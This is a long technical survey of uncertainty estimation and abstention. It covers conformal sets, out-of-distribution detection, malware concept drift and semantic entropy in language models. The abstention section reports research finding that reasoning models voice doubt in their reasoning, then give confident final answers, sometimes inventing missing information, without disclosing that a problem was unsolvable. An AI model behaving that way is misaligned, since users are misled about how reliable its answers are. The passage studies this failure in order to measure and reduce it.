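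The guarantee is an average over inputs, so the sets can miss the true label much more often for ambiguous digits than for clear ones. It also doesn't mean that when a set contains a single label, that label is right 95% of the time. Suppose a two-class system returns both labels for 300 of 1,000 images and one label for the other 700. Sets with both labels can't miss, so if 50 sets miss the true label, all 50 are among the 700 single-label sets, which gives those sets an error rate of 7.1%.

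The guarantee doesn't cover anomalous inputs. A teapot has no true label on the list, and it isn't exchangeable with the calibration digits. The guarantee does limit false alarms on familiar inputs. An empty set always misses the true label, so at ε = 0.05, at most 5% of familiar inputs can get one on average. How many teapots get an empty set depends on the measure of strangeness.

### Points in neither region

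*Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) uses a similar construction but treats the empty set differently. There are two classes, and the designer sets a maximum error for each. The method chooses a region for each class, and an example counts as an error if it falls outside the region of its own class. The classifier abstains where the regions overlap. The method aims to make the overlap as unlikely as possible while keeping both errors within their limits. Kalan and colleagues credit Lei (2014) with a closely related framework.

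A point may also lie in neither region. Kalan and colleagues allow the classifier to assign such points to class 0. This is harmless by their criteria, because extending the class 0 region into empty space can't raise the error for class 0 and doesn't increase the overlap. But if class 0 is "healthy", the classifier could label a scan healthy even though it resembles neither group's scans. A conformal classifier with a distance-based score would probably return an empty set for the same scan.

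Liu and colleagues give an example with two overlapping clusters, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A classifier that labels every point can get both errors down to 7.9%. If each error must be at most 5%, the best regions for the two classes overlap in a band where x + y is between −0.33 and 0.33. The classifier abstains in this band, which contains 6.8% of points from the two clusters.

If the error limit is relaxed to 10%, the regions no longer need to overlap. Each can exclude the least typical tenth of its class, which leaves the ambiguous points in a gap between the regions. A point in neither region can therefore be ambiguous or anomalous, depending on the error limits and on how the method builds its regions.

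### The objection to using classifiers

The methods above assume that a network trained to separate known classes has learned something useful about unknown ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Density and distance measure how unusual an input's features are, and entropy measures how uncertain the network is about which known label to give. Neither directly shows whether the input comes from a different distribution. In the first table, for example, entropy is high for one anomalous row and low for the other.

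They object to distances because a classifier may not learn features it doesn't need for separating its training classes. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs, and the two animals overlapped heavily in feature space. A distance-based score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Entropy depends on the same features, so it has the same weakness.

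Li and colleagues then measured how much of the error was unavoidable in four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs using features from both. It still made errors on difficult collections. The researchers treat these errors as irreducible for any method based on the same features, although a non-linear oracle might have made fewer.

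Distance scores had another source of error that the oracle didn't, because they use every direction in feature space, including many irrelevant to the anomaly in question. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. An abstention class trained on outliers has the same difficulty.

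Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch remains despite the usual remedies, including ensembles, training on example outliers, larger models and combinations of features with raw scores. Their claim is about what such methods can guarantee, and they accept that some achieve reasonable results on benchmarks.

### Replies to the objection

Some failures may come from the tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos were labeled anomalous even though the training data included them, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

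This mistake leaves a recognisable pattern in which a supervised classifier separates the supposed anomalies almost perfectly, while the best detector that doesn't use labels has an AUROC below 0.65. In a controlled test, the pattern appeared in 18 of 20 cases with the mistake and one of 32 without it. It appeared in only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, and that pair was known to be hard. Contaminated tests therefore can't explain the general problem that Li and colleagues describe.

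Balachandran's corrected results support much of their case. In 19 clean settings, a supervised classifier with access to the anomalies separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector without such access matched it. The features usually contained the necessary information, but the detectors had no way to identify which part of it mattered. Balachandran, an independent researcher working alone, presents the work as a complement to the objection, not a rebuttal.

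A more practical reply is to improve the features. On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of photographs from outside the ImageNet classes, DDU achieved an AUROC of 71% with a ResNet-50, compared with 51% for softmax entropy. Pearce and colleagues found that broad pretraining removed almost all the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features. A network that has learned about many animals is more likely to separate dogs from cats, even if its current task doesn't require it. Broad pretraining makes failures less common, but it doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the feature that matters for the next anomaly.

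### Near and far anomalies

The objection is strongest for near anomalies, which resemble a learned class. For a network trained to recognize cats and trucks, a dog is a near anomaly and a page of handwriting is a far one. Mukhoti and colleagues' results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 show why averaging over both kinds can be misleading. The table gives the AUROC for house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, and for CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other animals and objects.

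| Score | House numbers (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% |
| Feature density, one covariance shared by all classes | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Feature density, a separate covariance for each class (DDU) | 97.9% | 91.3% |

The shared covariance was best on the far anomalies and worst on the near ones, where it did worse than plain entropy. This fits Li and colleagues' point that the best measure of distance depends on the anomaly. A designer who tested only on house numbers would choose the wrong score for detecting unfamiliar animals.

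Near anomalies are also hard to tell from ambiguous inputs. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives a photograph of a fox. The fox's features may lie between the two classes, in a region that unusual cats and dogs also occupy. DDU would assign the photograph high density and high entropy, and label it ambiguous. A person asked to choose between "cat" and "dog" would see at once that neither is right, so the options should always include "none of these".

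### Combining similarity, distance and score size

Similarity-distance-magnitude activations, a recent alternative to softmax, combine several warning signs in the class probabilities themselves. In place of exp(z_k), the formula uses a base and an exponent that depend on the training data:

p_k = (2 + q)^(d·z_k) / Σⱼ (2 + q)^(d·z_j)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k. The similarity term q counts the training examples, starting from the nearest, that have the predicted label and were correctly classified, and stops at the first that doesn't meet both conditions. The distance term d falls from 1 towards 0 as the input moves away from the training data. When d reaches 0, all classes get the same probability, however large the raw scores are.

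| Two-class input | Lead in raw score | q | d | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Ambiguous and familiar | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Confident but far from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Softmax would give the last input a probability of 0.95, so the new formula is much safer for deciding whether to abstain. It can still miss a near anomaly whose features match a learned class, because q would be high and d close to 1. The final probability is also the same for the ambiguous input and the distant one, so the user has to keep q, d and the raw scores to tell them apart.

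## What happens when the classes themselves change over time?

The methods so far rely on training data that still describe the classes, but in malware detection the data soon go out of date. A detector labels programs as malicious or benign using features such as the permissions they request and the web addresses they contain. Criminals keep rewriting malicious programs to avoid detection, and benign software changes too.

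Reliable labels arrive late, if at all. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, who study how malware detectors age, cite the security company Kaspersky's count of 815,735 new malicious installation packages for mobile devices in 2025. Analysts can examine only a small fraction of such programs, and antivirus verdicts on a program can change over time. For most new programs, a detector's owner has only the detector's scores to rely on.

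### Which changes can entropy register?

Let x be a program's features and y its label. The mix of features, P(x), can change over time, for example if more programs start to use a new advertising library. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) covers only changes of this kind, in which P(y | x), the chance that a program with given features is malicious, stays the same.

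A label covers different inputs when P(y | x) changes. Suppose 10% of the programs with certain features were malicious last year, and 60% are this year. A detector trained last year still assigns each of them a 0.1 probability of being malicious and classifies them as benign. Its error rate on them has risen from 10% to 60%, but its predictive entropy is still 0.47 bits. A fixed network's entropy depends only on x, so if the mix of features stays the same, no statistic based on entropy can detect that the labels have changed.

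A new malware family can cause either kind of change. If its features are new, P(x) changes, and entropy may rise, or it may stay low because networks can be confident far from their training data. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes the harder case of a family whose features look just like those of benign programs. No score computed from those features can separate the two, so only labels or new features would help.

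A detector with two classes can still correctly call a new family malicious, but a classifier that names known families has no correct label for it. Barbero and colleagues note that security researchers call all these changes "concept drift" because it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a detector's errors.

Some systems detect drift without using labels. *METER* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) trains an evidential network to recognise inputs that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and updates the system when recent inputs differ enough from older ones. This method responds to changes in the inputs, but it misses cases where the same inputs acquire different labels, because the reconstruction error stays the same.

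### Measuring drift by distance

CADE, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, measures how far a program is from the known classes. It trains an autoencoder on the programs' features and adds a contrastive loss for pairs of programs. If two programs are a distance d apart in the compressed space, this loss is

d² if they belong to the same class

max(0, m − d)² if they belong to different classes

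The first line pulls each class together, and the second pushes different classes at least m apart. With m = 10, two programs from different classes add 36 to the loss at a distance of 4 and nothing at a distance of 12.

After training, CADE calculates the centre of each class and the distance of every training program from its own centre. For class c, let M_c be the median of these distances. The median absolute deviation, MAD_c, is the median of the differences between the distances and M_c, ignoring their signs. In simplified form, the score of a new program at distance d_c from the centre is

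(d_c − M_c) / MAD_c

CADE takes the lowest score over all the classes and flags the program as drifting if it is above a threshold.

The scaling accounts for some classes being more varied than others, and a few odd training programs have little effect on it. Suppose a class has five training programs at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from its centre. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so a new program at a distance of 9 gets a score of 6. If CADE used the mean and standard deviation, the program at distance 10 would raise both, and the score would be only 1.6.

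Like DUQ, CADE can give a program halfway between two well-separated centres the same score as one from a new family.

### Rejecting programs that fit their label poorly

Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues published in 2017, uses the p-values of conformal prediction to assess another classifier's labels. It rejects a label if the program's "credibility", which is its p-value for the class the classifier chose, is below the threshold for that class. Drift breaks the assumption behind conformal prediction's guarantee, so the method can't guarantee a fixed error rate.

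The original version trained a new classifier for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their successor, Transcendent, took 11.5 hours when it instead set aside one group of labelled programs for calibration. A slower version of Transcendent divides the training data into ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each leaving out a different part for calibration. It accepts a label only if most of the ten classifiers' predictions pass.

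Barbero and colleagues also made the test more realistic. The original Android test simulated drift by joining two separate collections, which made the change unusually abrupt. Their test instead used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android programs in date order. They trained and calibrated on programs from 2014, then tested on each of the next 48 months. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted programs while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration programs.

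F1 is a common measure of detection that ignores benign programs with correct labels:

F1 = 2 × detections / (2 × detections + false alarms + missed malware)

The table gives its average over the 48 months.

| Calibration | No rejection | Accepted by credibility | Accepted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Ten groups, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

With one calibration group, rejecting predictions with low credibility kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, whereas the classifier without rejection became worse than random in under a year. The rejected programs had an F1 of zero, which means that none of them was correctly labeled as malware. Barbero and colleagues concluded that every rejected label was wrong, but some rejected benign programs could have been labeled correctly, because F1 doesn't count correct benign labels.

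The large advantage over probabilities is also hard to explain. For linear classifiers like the one in this test, Barbero and colleagues illustrate strangeness as closeness to the boundary between the classes. If the probability also depends only on distance from the boundary, credibility and probability rank the programs with a given label in the same order. With one calibration group, every credibility threshold would then have an equivalent probability threshold. The difference would have to come from the thresholds the search found or from small differences between the classifiers (without rejection, the one in the probability test had an F1 of 0.41).

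With this measure of strangeness, low credibility may indicate ambiguity instead of drift, as with conformal label sets. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of rejection depends on the measure.

Credibility also worked better than probabilities on Windows programs from 2017. On PDF files collected over five weeks in 2012, which had much less drift, probabilities worked far better than they had on Android. Credibility still raised the F1 of accepted files to 1.0 in most test periods.

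### Does confidence stay reliable?

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, developed AURORA, a set of tests for whether a detector's confidence continues to identify its errors. An expanded version from 2026 uses Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Android programs from 2021 to 2024. Each detector trained on the 2021 programs, then labelled new ones month by month. At the end of each month, it received the correct labels for 400 programs, chosen by an uncertainty score, and retrained.

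The comparison covered ten detectors and four versions of Transcendent over 30 months. DeepDrebin is a plain neural network from 2017. DRMD, from 2026, uses reinforcement learning to learn classification and rejection together. HCC gives each program a pseudo-loss, which measures how badly the program fits with its nearest neighbours in the training data. The table also gives failure AUROC, the AUROC for telling wrong labels from right ones.

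| Detector and score | F1 before abstaining | Share of errors among the 400 most uncertain | Change in F1 after abstaining (points) | Failure AUROC, first and last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, softmax | 38.5% | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72, 0.65 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent with five groups | 38.4% | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71, 0.61 |
| DRMD | 43.5% | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74, 0.62 |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64, 0.65 |
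| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62, 0.48 |
| CADE, softmax | 38.3% | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.54, 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56, 0.51 |

Choosing 400 programs at random would have caught 11.7% of the errors on average. Choosing them by any of the scores caught more, but always less than a third. Every detector's F1 also fell by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month, despite the monthly retraining.

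The two CADE rows use the same predictions, so they directly compare distance with softmax. Softmax ranked errors better on Hypercube. Among the 1% of programs with the lowest distance scores, 16.8% were misclassified, about twice the overall error rate. Many errors lay at distances from the class centres that were typical of the training data, contrary to CADE's assumption that errors lie far from those centres. Malware that closely resembles benign software would produce this pattern.

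Distance did better than softmax on two of the three older collections. Herzog and colleagues averaged the error over all coverage levels and subtracted the average for a perfect ranking. With 50 new labels a month, this excess error was 1.94 percentage points for distance and 4.15 for softmax on the APIGraph collection, and 4.65 for distance and 6.11 for softmax on Barbero and colleagues' data. On Hypercube, with 400 labels a month, it was 8.20 for distance and 7.04 for softmax.

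Abstaining lowered F1 for nine of the 16 scores, even though every score found errors better than chance. Suppose, for example, that a detector finds 60 of 100 malicious programs in a batch of 1,000 and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.67. It then abstains on 50 programs, of which 30 are correct detections, 10 are missed malicious programs and 10 are false alarms. The error rate on the remaining programs falls from 6% to 4.2%, but F1 falls to 0.60 because half of the detections have gone to the analysts. If the analysts confirm those detections, security has not suffered, though 30 of the 50 reviews were of labels that were already right. Herzog and colleagues note that F1 on accepted programs doesn't measure the outcome after review.

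Transcendent improved F1 on accepted programs in all four versions. The gain may come from converting scores to p-values separately for each predicted class, which changes how doubtful detections rank against doubtful benign labels. But Transcendent's ability to separate errors from correct labels declined faster than that of the detectors it was built on.

Methods designed for drift kept only part of their advantage. DRMD had the best F1 on Hypercube, but HCC and CADE were within a percentage point of DeepDrebin, which had the best overall ranking of errors. With 50 labels a month, HCC led DeepDrebin by 75.1% to 54.2% on AndroZoo, another older collection. DeepDrebin was slightly ahead on APIGraph. HCC's small lead on Hypercube may understate its performance, because Herzog and colleagues did not use its original training procedure there.

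A steady F1 doesn't guarantee reliable confidence either. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 percentage points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, its confidence tended to be slightly higher for programs it mislabelled than for those it labelled correctly.

### A budget of 80 reviews a day

Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day. Suppose such a company receives 1,000 programs a day and sets its threshold so that the detector abstains on 80. At first, the detector misclassifies 50 programs a day, including 30 of those 80. The analysts correct those 30 errors, leaving 20 among the 920 accepted programs, or 2.2%.

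A year later, the detector makes 150 errors a day, and 200 programs a day exceed the old threshold. If the company keeps that threshold, 120 of those programs go unreviewed each day. After 30 days, the backlog is 3,600 programs, which would take 45 days to clear even if no more arrived.

If the company raises the threshold so that only 80 programs exceed it, the backlog stops growing. But if 48 of those 80 have wrong labels, 102 errors remain among the 920 accepted programs, an error rate of 11.1%. Even a perfect score would leave 70 errors, or 7.6%, because the analysts can't review more than 80 programs. To lower the error rate, the company needs a better detector or more analysts.

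The analysts' workload can also fall while errors rise. If the classifier labels new malware benign with high confidence, perhaps only 40 programs a day will exceed the threshold, even as more malware gets through.

Limiting the share of rejected programs doesn't keep analysts from being overloaded either, since they can review only a fixed number a day. Barbero and colleagues' limit of 15% was about 20 programs a day in their data, and actual rejections averaged about 26. At 1,000 arrivals a day, 15% would be 150, almost twice what the team could review.

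### Keeping the threshold up to date

AURORA resets the threshold each month using the scores from the previous six months, without labels. For a target of 400 reviews a month, the new threshold is the 2,400th highest score from those six months. This kept the workload closer to the target than a fixed threshold did, but analysts still received fewer programs than intended with 13 of the 16 scores and more than intended with the other three. In a test with 50 new labels a month, the number of programs sent to analysts using CADE's softmax score ranged from 33 to 2,216 a month.

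Tied scores caused some of CADE's problems. If 1,000 programs have the same score, a threshold must reject all of them or none. The ties also make the 35.5-point loss in the table a poor guide to how softmax would perform with a finer ranking.

Barbero and colleagues treat a rising rejection rate as a sign that the detector is deteriorating. Repeatedly resetting the threshold to get 80 reviews a day can hide this sign, because it keeps the rejection rate roughly constant. To keep the sign visible, the owner can also record how many programs the original threshold would have rejected.

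### Retraining on rejected programs

Programs analysts review can become new training data. More labels generally helped in Herzog and colleagues' tests. DRMD's average F1 was 33.1% with 50 labels a month and 43.5% with 400, although the two figures come from separate sets of runs.

The labels must come from somewhere other than the detector. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, which updates itself using its own predictions as labels. It remained effective for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as wrong predictions became training data for the next update. DroidEvolver's drift score also rejected more correct predictions than it kept.

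Even with correct labels, rejected programs are a biased sample. Analysts never see the programs that the detector confidently misclassifies, so their reviews can't measure its accuracy on the programs it accepts. The company could reserve ten of its 80 daily reviews for accepted programs chosen at random. If 11% of accepted programs had wrong labels, 300 such reviews over a month would find about 33 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. These reviews could also reveal a change in what "malicious" covers.

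## What does semantic uncertainty mean for language models, and does entropy fail there too?

In work on language models, "semantic uncertainty" means doubt about the meaning of an answer. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so predictive entropy can be calculated over answers instead of classes. But many answers differ only in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that could write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". Its entropy over wordings is high, although there is no doubt about the answer.

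### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before taking the entropy. Nobody can list every answer a model might write, so the method works from a sample:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
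3. Add up the probabilities in each group and take the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's provider hides the probabilities, p(c) can instead be the share of samples in the group.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets the same answer in ten different wordings, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Australia's capital is Canberra". If each wording counts as a separate answer, each has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. But all ten answers imply one another, so they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If instead six wordings mean Canberra and four mean Sydney, the entropy over wordings is still 3.32 bits, while the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

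The result depends on how well the groups match real differences in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model to test whether one answer implies another, and its judgements agreed with their own labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The two-way test can be too strict. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The year doesn't imply the exact date, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

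### The original results

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's samples had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when its answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the distinct meanings reached 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.66.

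*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687 and did worse on questions from a different collection than its training questions.

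They also tested 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4. Two versions of a biography may cover different facts, so comparing whole passages would exaggerate the disagreement. They therefore turned each claim into questions and sampled new answers. Semantic entropy again did better overall than asking the model about its own claims, although one version of that check did slightly better once 20% of the claims had been rejected.

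Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They excluded errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. They also did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Cost and competition

Computing semantic entropy requires generating several answers to each question and comparing them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduced the number of samples needed for the same performance by 41% on average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which aim to get a similar signal with less computation.

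Semantic entropy's advantage over simpler scores was also smaller in a more recent test. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1. It used the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting answers by their score works no better than chance and 1 if it always removes the worst answers first. On clear questions with one right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589, while a version of entropy over wordings scored 0.587 and the average entropy per token scored 0.593. Newer models may phrase short factual answers more consistently, in which case grouping answers by meaning would make less difference.

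### Two readings of one question

The problems with predictive entropy return once the answers are grouped by meaning. In the table, each row shows ten sampled answers.

| Question | Meanings of the ten answers | Semantic entropy (bits) | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | 10 Canberra | 0 | Correct answer |
| Capital of Australia? | 10 Sydney | 0 | Consistent error |
| Capital of Australia? | 5 Canberra, 5 Sydney | 1 | Missing knowledge |
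| Capital of Georgia? | 5 Tbilisi, 5 Atlanta | 1 | Two valid readings |
| Capital of Georgia? | 10 Atlanta | 0 | Two valid readings, one ignored |
| Name a desert animal | 10 different animals | 3.32 | Many correct answers |

When asked for the capital of Georgia, a model that has learned the capitals of both the country and the US state can have semantic entropy as high as that of a model guessing between Canberra and Sydney for Australia. This is similar to the even split between 6 and 9. An entropy threshold also accepts a consistent error, just as it accepts a confident label on a sideways digit. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which five wrong answers share one meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as ready to use as a safety gate in clinical work, but such a gate would let through any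 medical error that the model repeats consistently.

Entropy fails even more clearly on the desert animals, since all ten answers are right. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for confusing this kind of diversity with uncertainty. If N answers are equally good and the model gives each the same probability, the semantic entropy is log₂ N no matter how well the model has learned the subject.

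Goloburda and colleagues tested these cases with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set had one right answer. The second had several acceptable answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." They made the third by removing details from the first until nobody could answer it without clarification. On these ambiguous questions, a response counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification.

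| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores did worse in both harder settings. With several right answers, uncertainty rose on correct responses, as we would expect from the desert animals. But ambiguous questions often did not produce high uncertainty. The models almost never asked for clarification, and usually chose one reading and answered it consistently, as in the row with ten Atlantas. Their uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions they answered wrongly.

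So ambiguity raises semantic entropy only if the samples are spread across the readings, which depends on the model. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might detect the second reading more often.

### What kind of uncertainty is it?

Researchers disagree about what semantic entropy measures. *Semantic Energy* argues that it captures only aleatoric uncertainty, while Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors it detects to a lack of knowledge. Either can be right, depending on the question. Missing knowledge and ambiguity both raise semantic entropy, and because it is the predictive entropy of a single model, disagreement between models can't be used to separate them.

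The ambiguity is also hard to classify. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it aleatoric because even a perfect model couldn't resolve an ambiguous prompt, but Goloburda and colleagues point out that the user can resolve it by clarifying the question. Whether the uncertainty is reducible depends on what other information is available, as with the digit whose page might be upside down.

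As with image classifiers, a second measurement helps. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) predicted a model's errors from an uncertainty score and a signal of whether the question was ambiguous. Adding the signal improved the predictions for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.904 on TriviaQA. But training the predictor required questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, and such labels may not exist for other subjects.

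### No fixed list of classes

Entropy is calculated the same way for language models as for image classifiers, and it has the same two main failures, on ties and on confident errors. The models differ in what the probabilities are divided among. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that standard methods assume a fixed set of outputs, which language models don't have, and describes the work on language models as "still largely heuristic".

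A digit classifier always divides its probability among the same ten digits. Semantic entropy instead uses groups of sampled answers that share a meaning, so the groups change from question to question and depend on how strictly the method compares meanings. The number of samples also limits the score. Ten samples can give at most 3.32 bits, and an answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing among them.

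Image classes usually exclude one another, while several different answers to a question can all be correct. A language model can also cover both readings of a question in one answer, such as "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state". This is the best reply to the question about Georgia, but if half the samples give it and the other half say "Atlanta", the two-way test puts the two answers in separate groups and the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

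The most useful difference is that a language model can abstain in words. A softmax over ten digits has no output for "none of these", but a language model can reply that a question has no answer or that it needs more information. Researchers can then test abstention by reading the replies, without choosing a score or a threshold.

### Abstaining when information is missing

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one example, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or leave the user's intention unclear. A reply counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed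 out the problem. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Models abstained on anywhere from nearly all of these questions in one dataset to almost none in a medical one. Model size had almost no effect, even between the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The 20 models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

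Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on mathematics and science questions, where it had improved accuracy. Allowing one of the models to reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found signs inside reasoning models that a problem was unsolvable, even when the models did not mention this in their replies.

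Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training rewards are responsible. Chow's rule makes this plausible. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining is penalized as much as an error, so c is 1 and the threshold 1 − c is 0. The best policy is then to answer every question, however uncertain the answer. Instructions describing when to abstain increased abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixed the underlying weakness.

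### Training models to act on a gap

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately how often a model's reasoning mentions missing information and how often its final reply abstains. They then trained two reasoning models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. The model lists the information in the question, checks what is missing and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

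The training began with 1,091 examples of this format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for following the format, for acting in line with their own judgement, and for the result. Abstaining on an unanswerable question or correctly answering an answerable one scored 1. Abstaining on an answerable question scored −1, and any wrong or unsupported answer scored 0. A small extra reward discouraged long reasoning when a model failed to abstain.

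| Training | Mentioned the gap (DeepSeek / Qwen) | Abstained (DeepSeek / Qwen) | Correct on answerable questions (DeepSeek / Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% / 52.9% | 18.6% / 21.1% | 91.8% / 97.5% |
| None, but told to check for missing information | 56.5% / 72.8% | 52.7% / 65.8% | 89.1% / 94.0% |
| Reinforcement learning for the result only | 64.7% / 69.4% | 52.7% / 63.6% | 90.3% / 96.1% |
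| Judging answerability first | 88.7% / 72.9% | 88.5% / 72.4% | 86.8% / 93.4% |

The models abstained in about 40% of the cases where their reasoning had mentioned a gap before training, and in more than 99% afterwards. The format accounts for part of this, because a model that has written "unanswerable" has to stop. Training also helped both models detect more gaps, but prompting the untrained Qwen model to check for them worked almost as well. The trained Qwen model still missed more than a quarter of the gaps, and both models gave fewer correct answers to answerable questions after training.

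The rewards also train the model to abstain only when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns −1, so the model should guess even when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

Average entropy per token rose from 0.52 to 0.90 bits on questions with missing information. Gu and colleagues interpret this as the model preserving its uncertainty instead of confidently making up the missing information. In one geometry question, the high-entropy tokens were concentrated where the trained model described what the question had left out.

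But this is entropy over tokens, so it includes doubt about wording. The trained model also writes a different kind of text, with replies averaging about 350 tokens instead of more than 2,600. There are many ways to describe a missing premise, whereas the next step of a calculation is often predictable, so token entropy could rise even if the model were no less sure of its conclusion. If the model replied ten times, in different words, that the information was missing, the semantic entropy of those replies would be zero. A correct abstention would then have low semantic entropy, so a system that answered whenever the score was low would need to check the content of the replies.

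### Asking instead of abstaining

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* that when a model answers "I don't know", it often misses a chance to resolve its uncertainty. The model can search for a missing document, reason for longer about a difficult problem, or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. To choose correctly, it has to identify the cause of its uncertainty.

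They tested this on 650 cases, of which 250 lacked a document, 250 were ambiguous and 150 were too hard for the model without further reasoning. The best of six models identified the cause in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 49%. Always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 38%. One version of Llama came close to doing this. It labelled 97% of the ambiguous cases as ambiguous, but also most of the others, and scored 41%. For example, given a clear request for yoga classes in New York and an irrelevant document about classes in London, a model might ask whether the user meant London.

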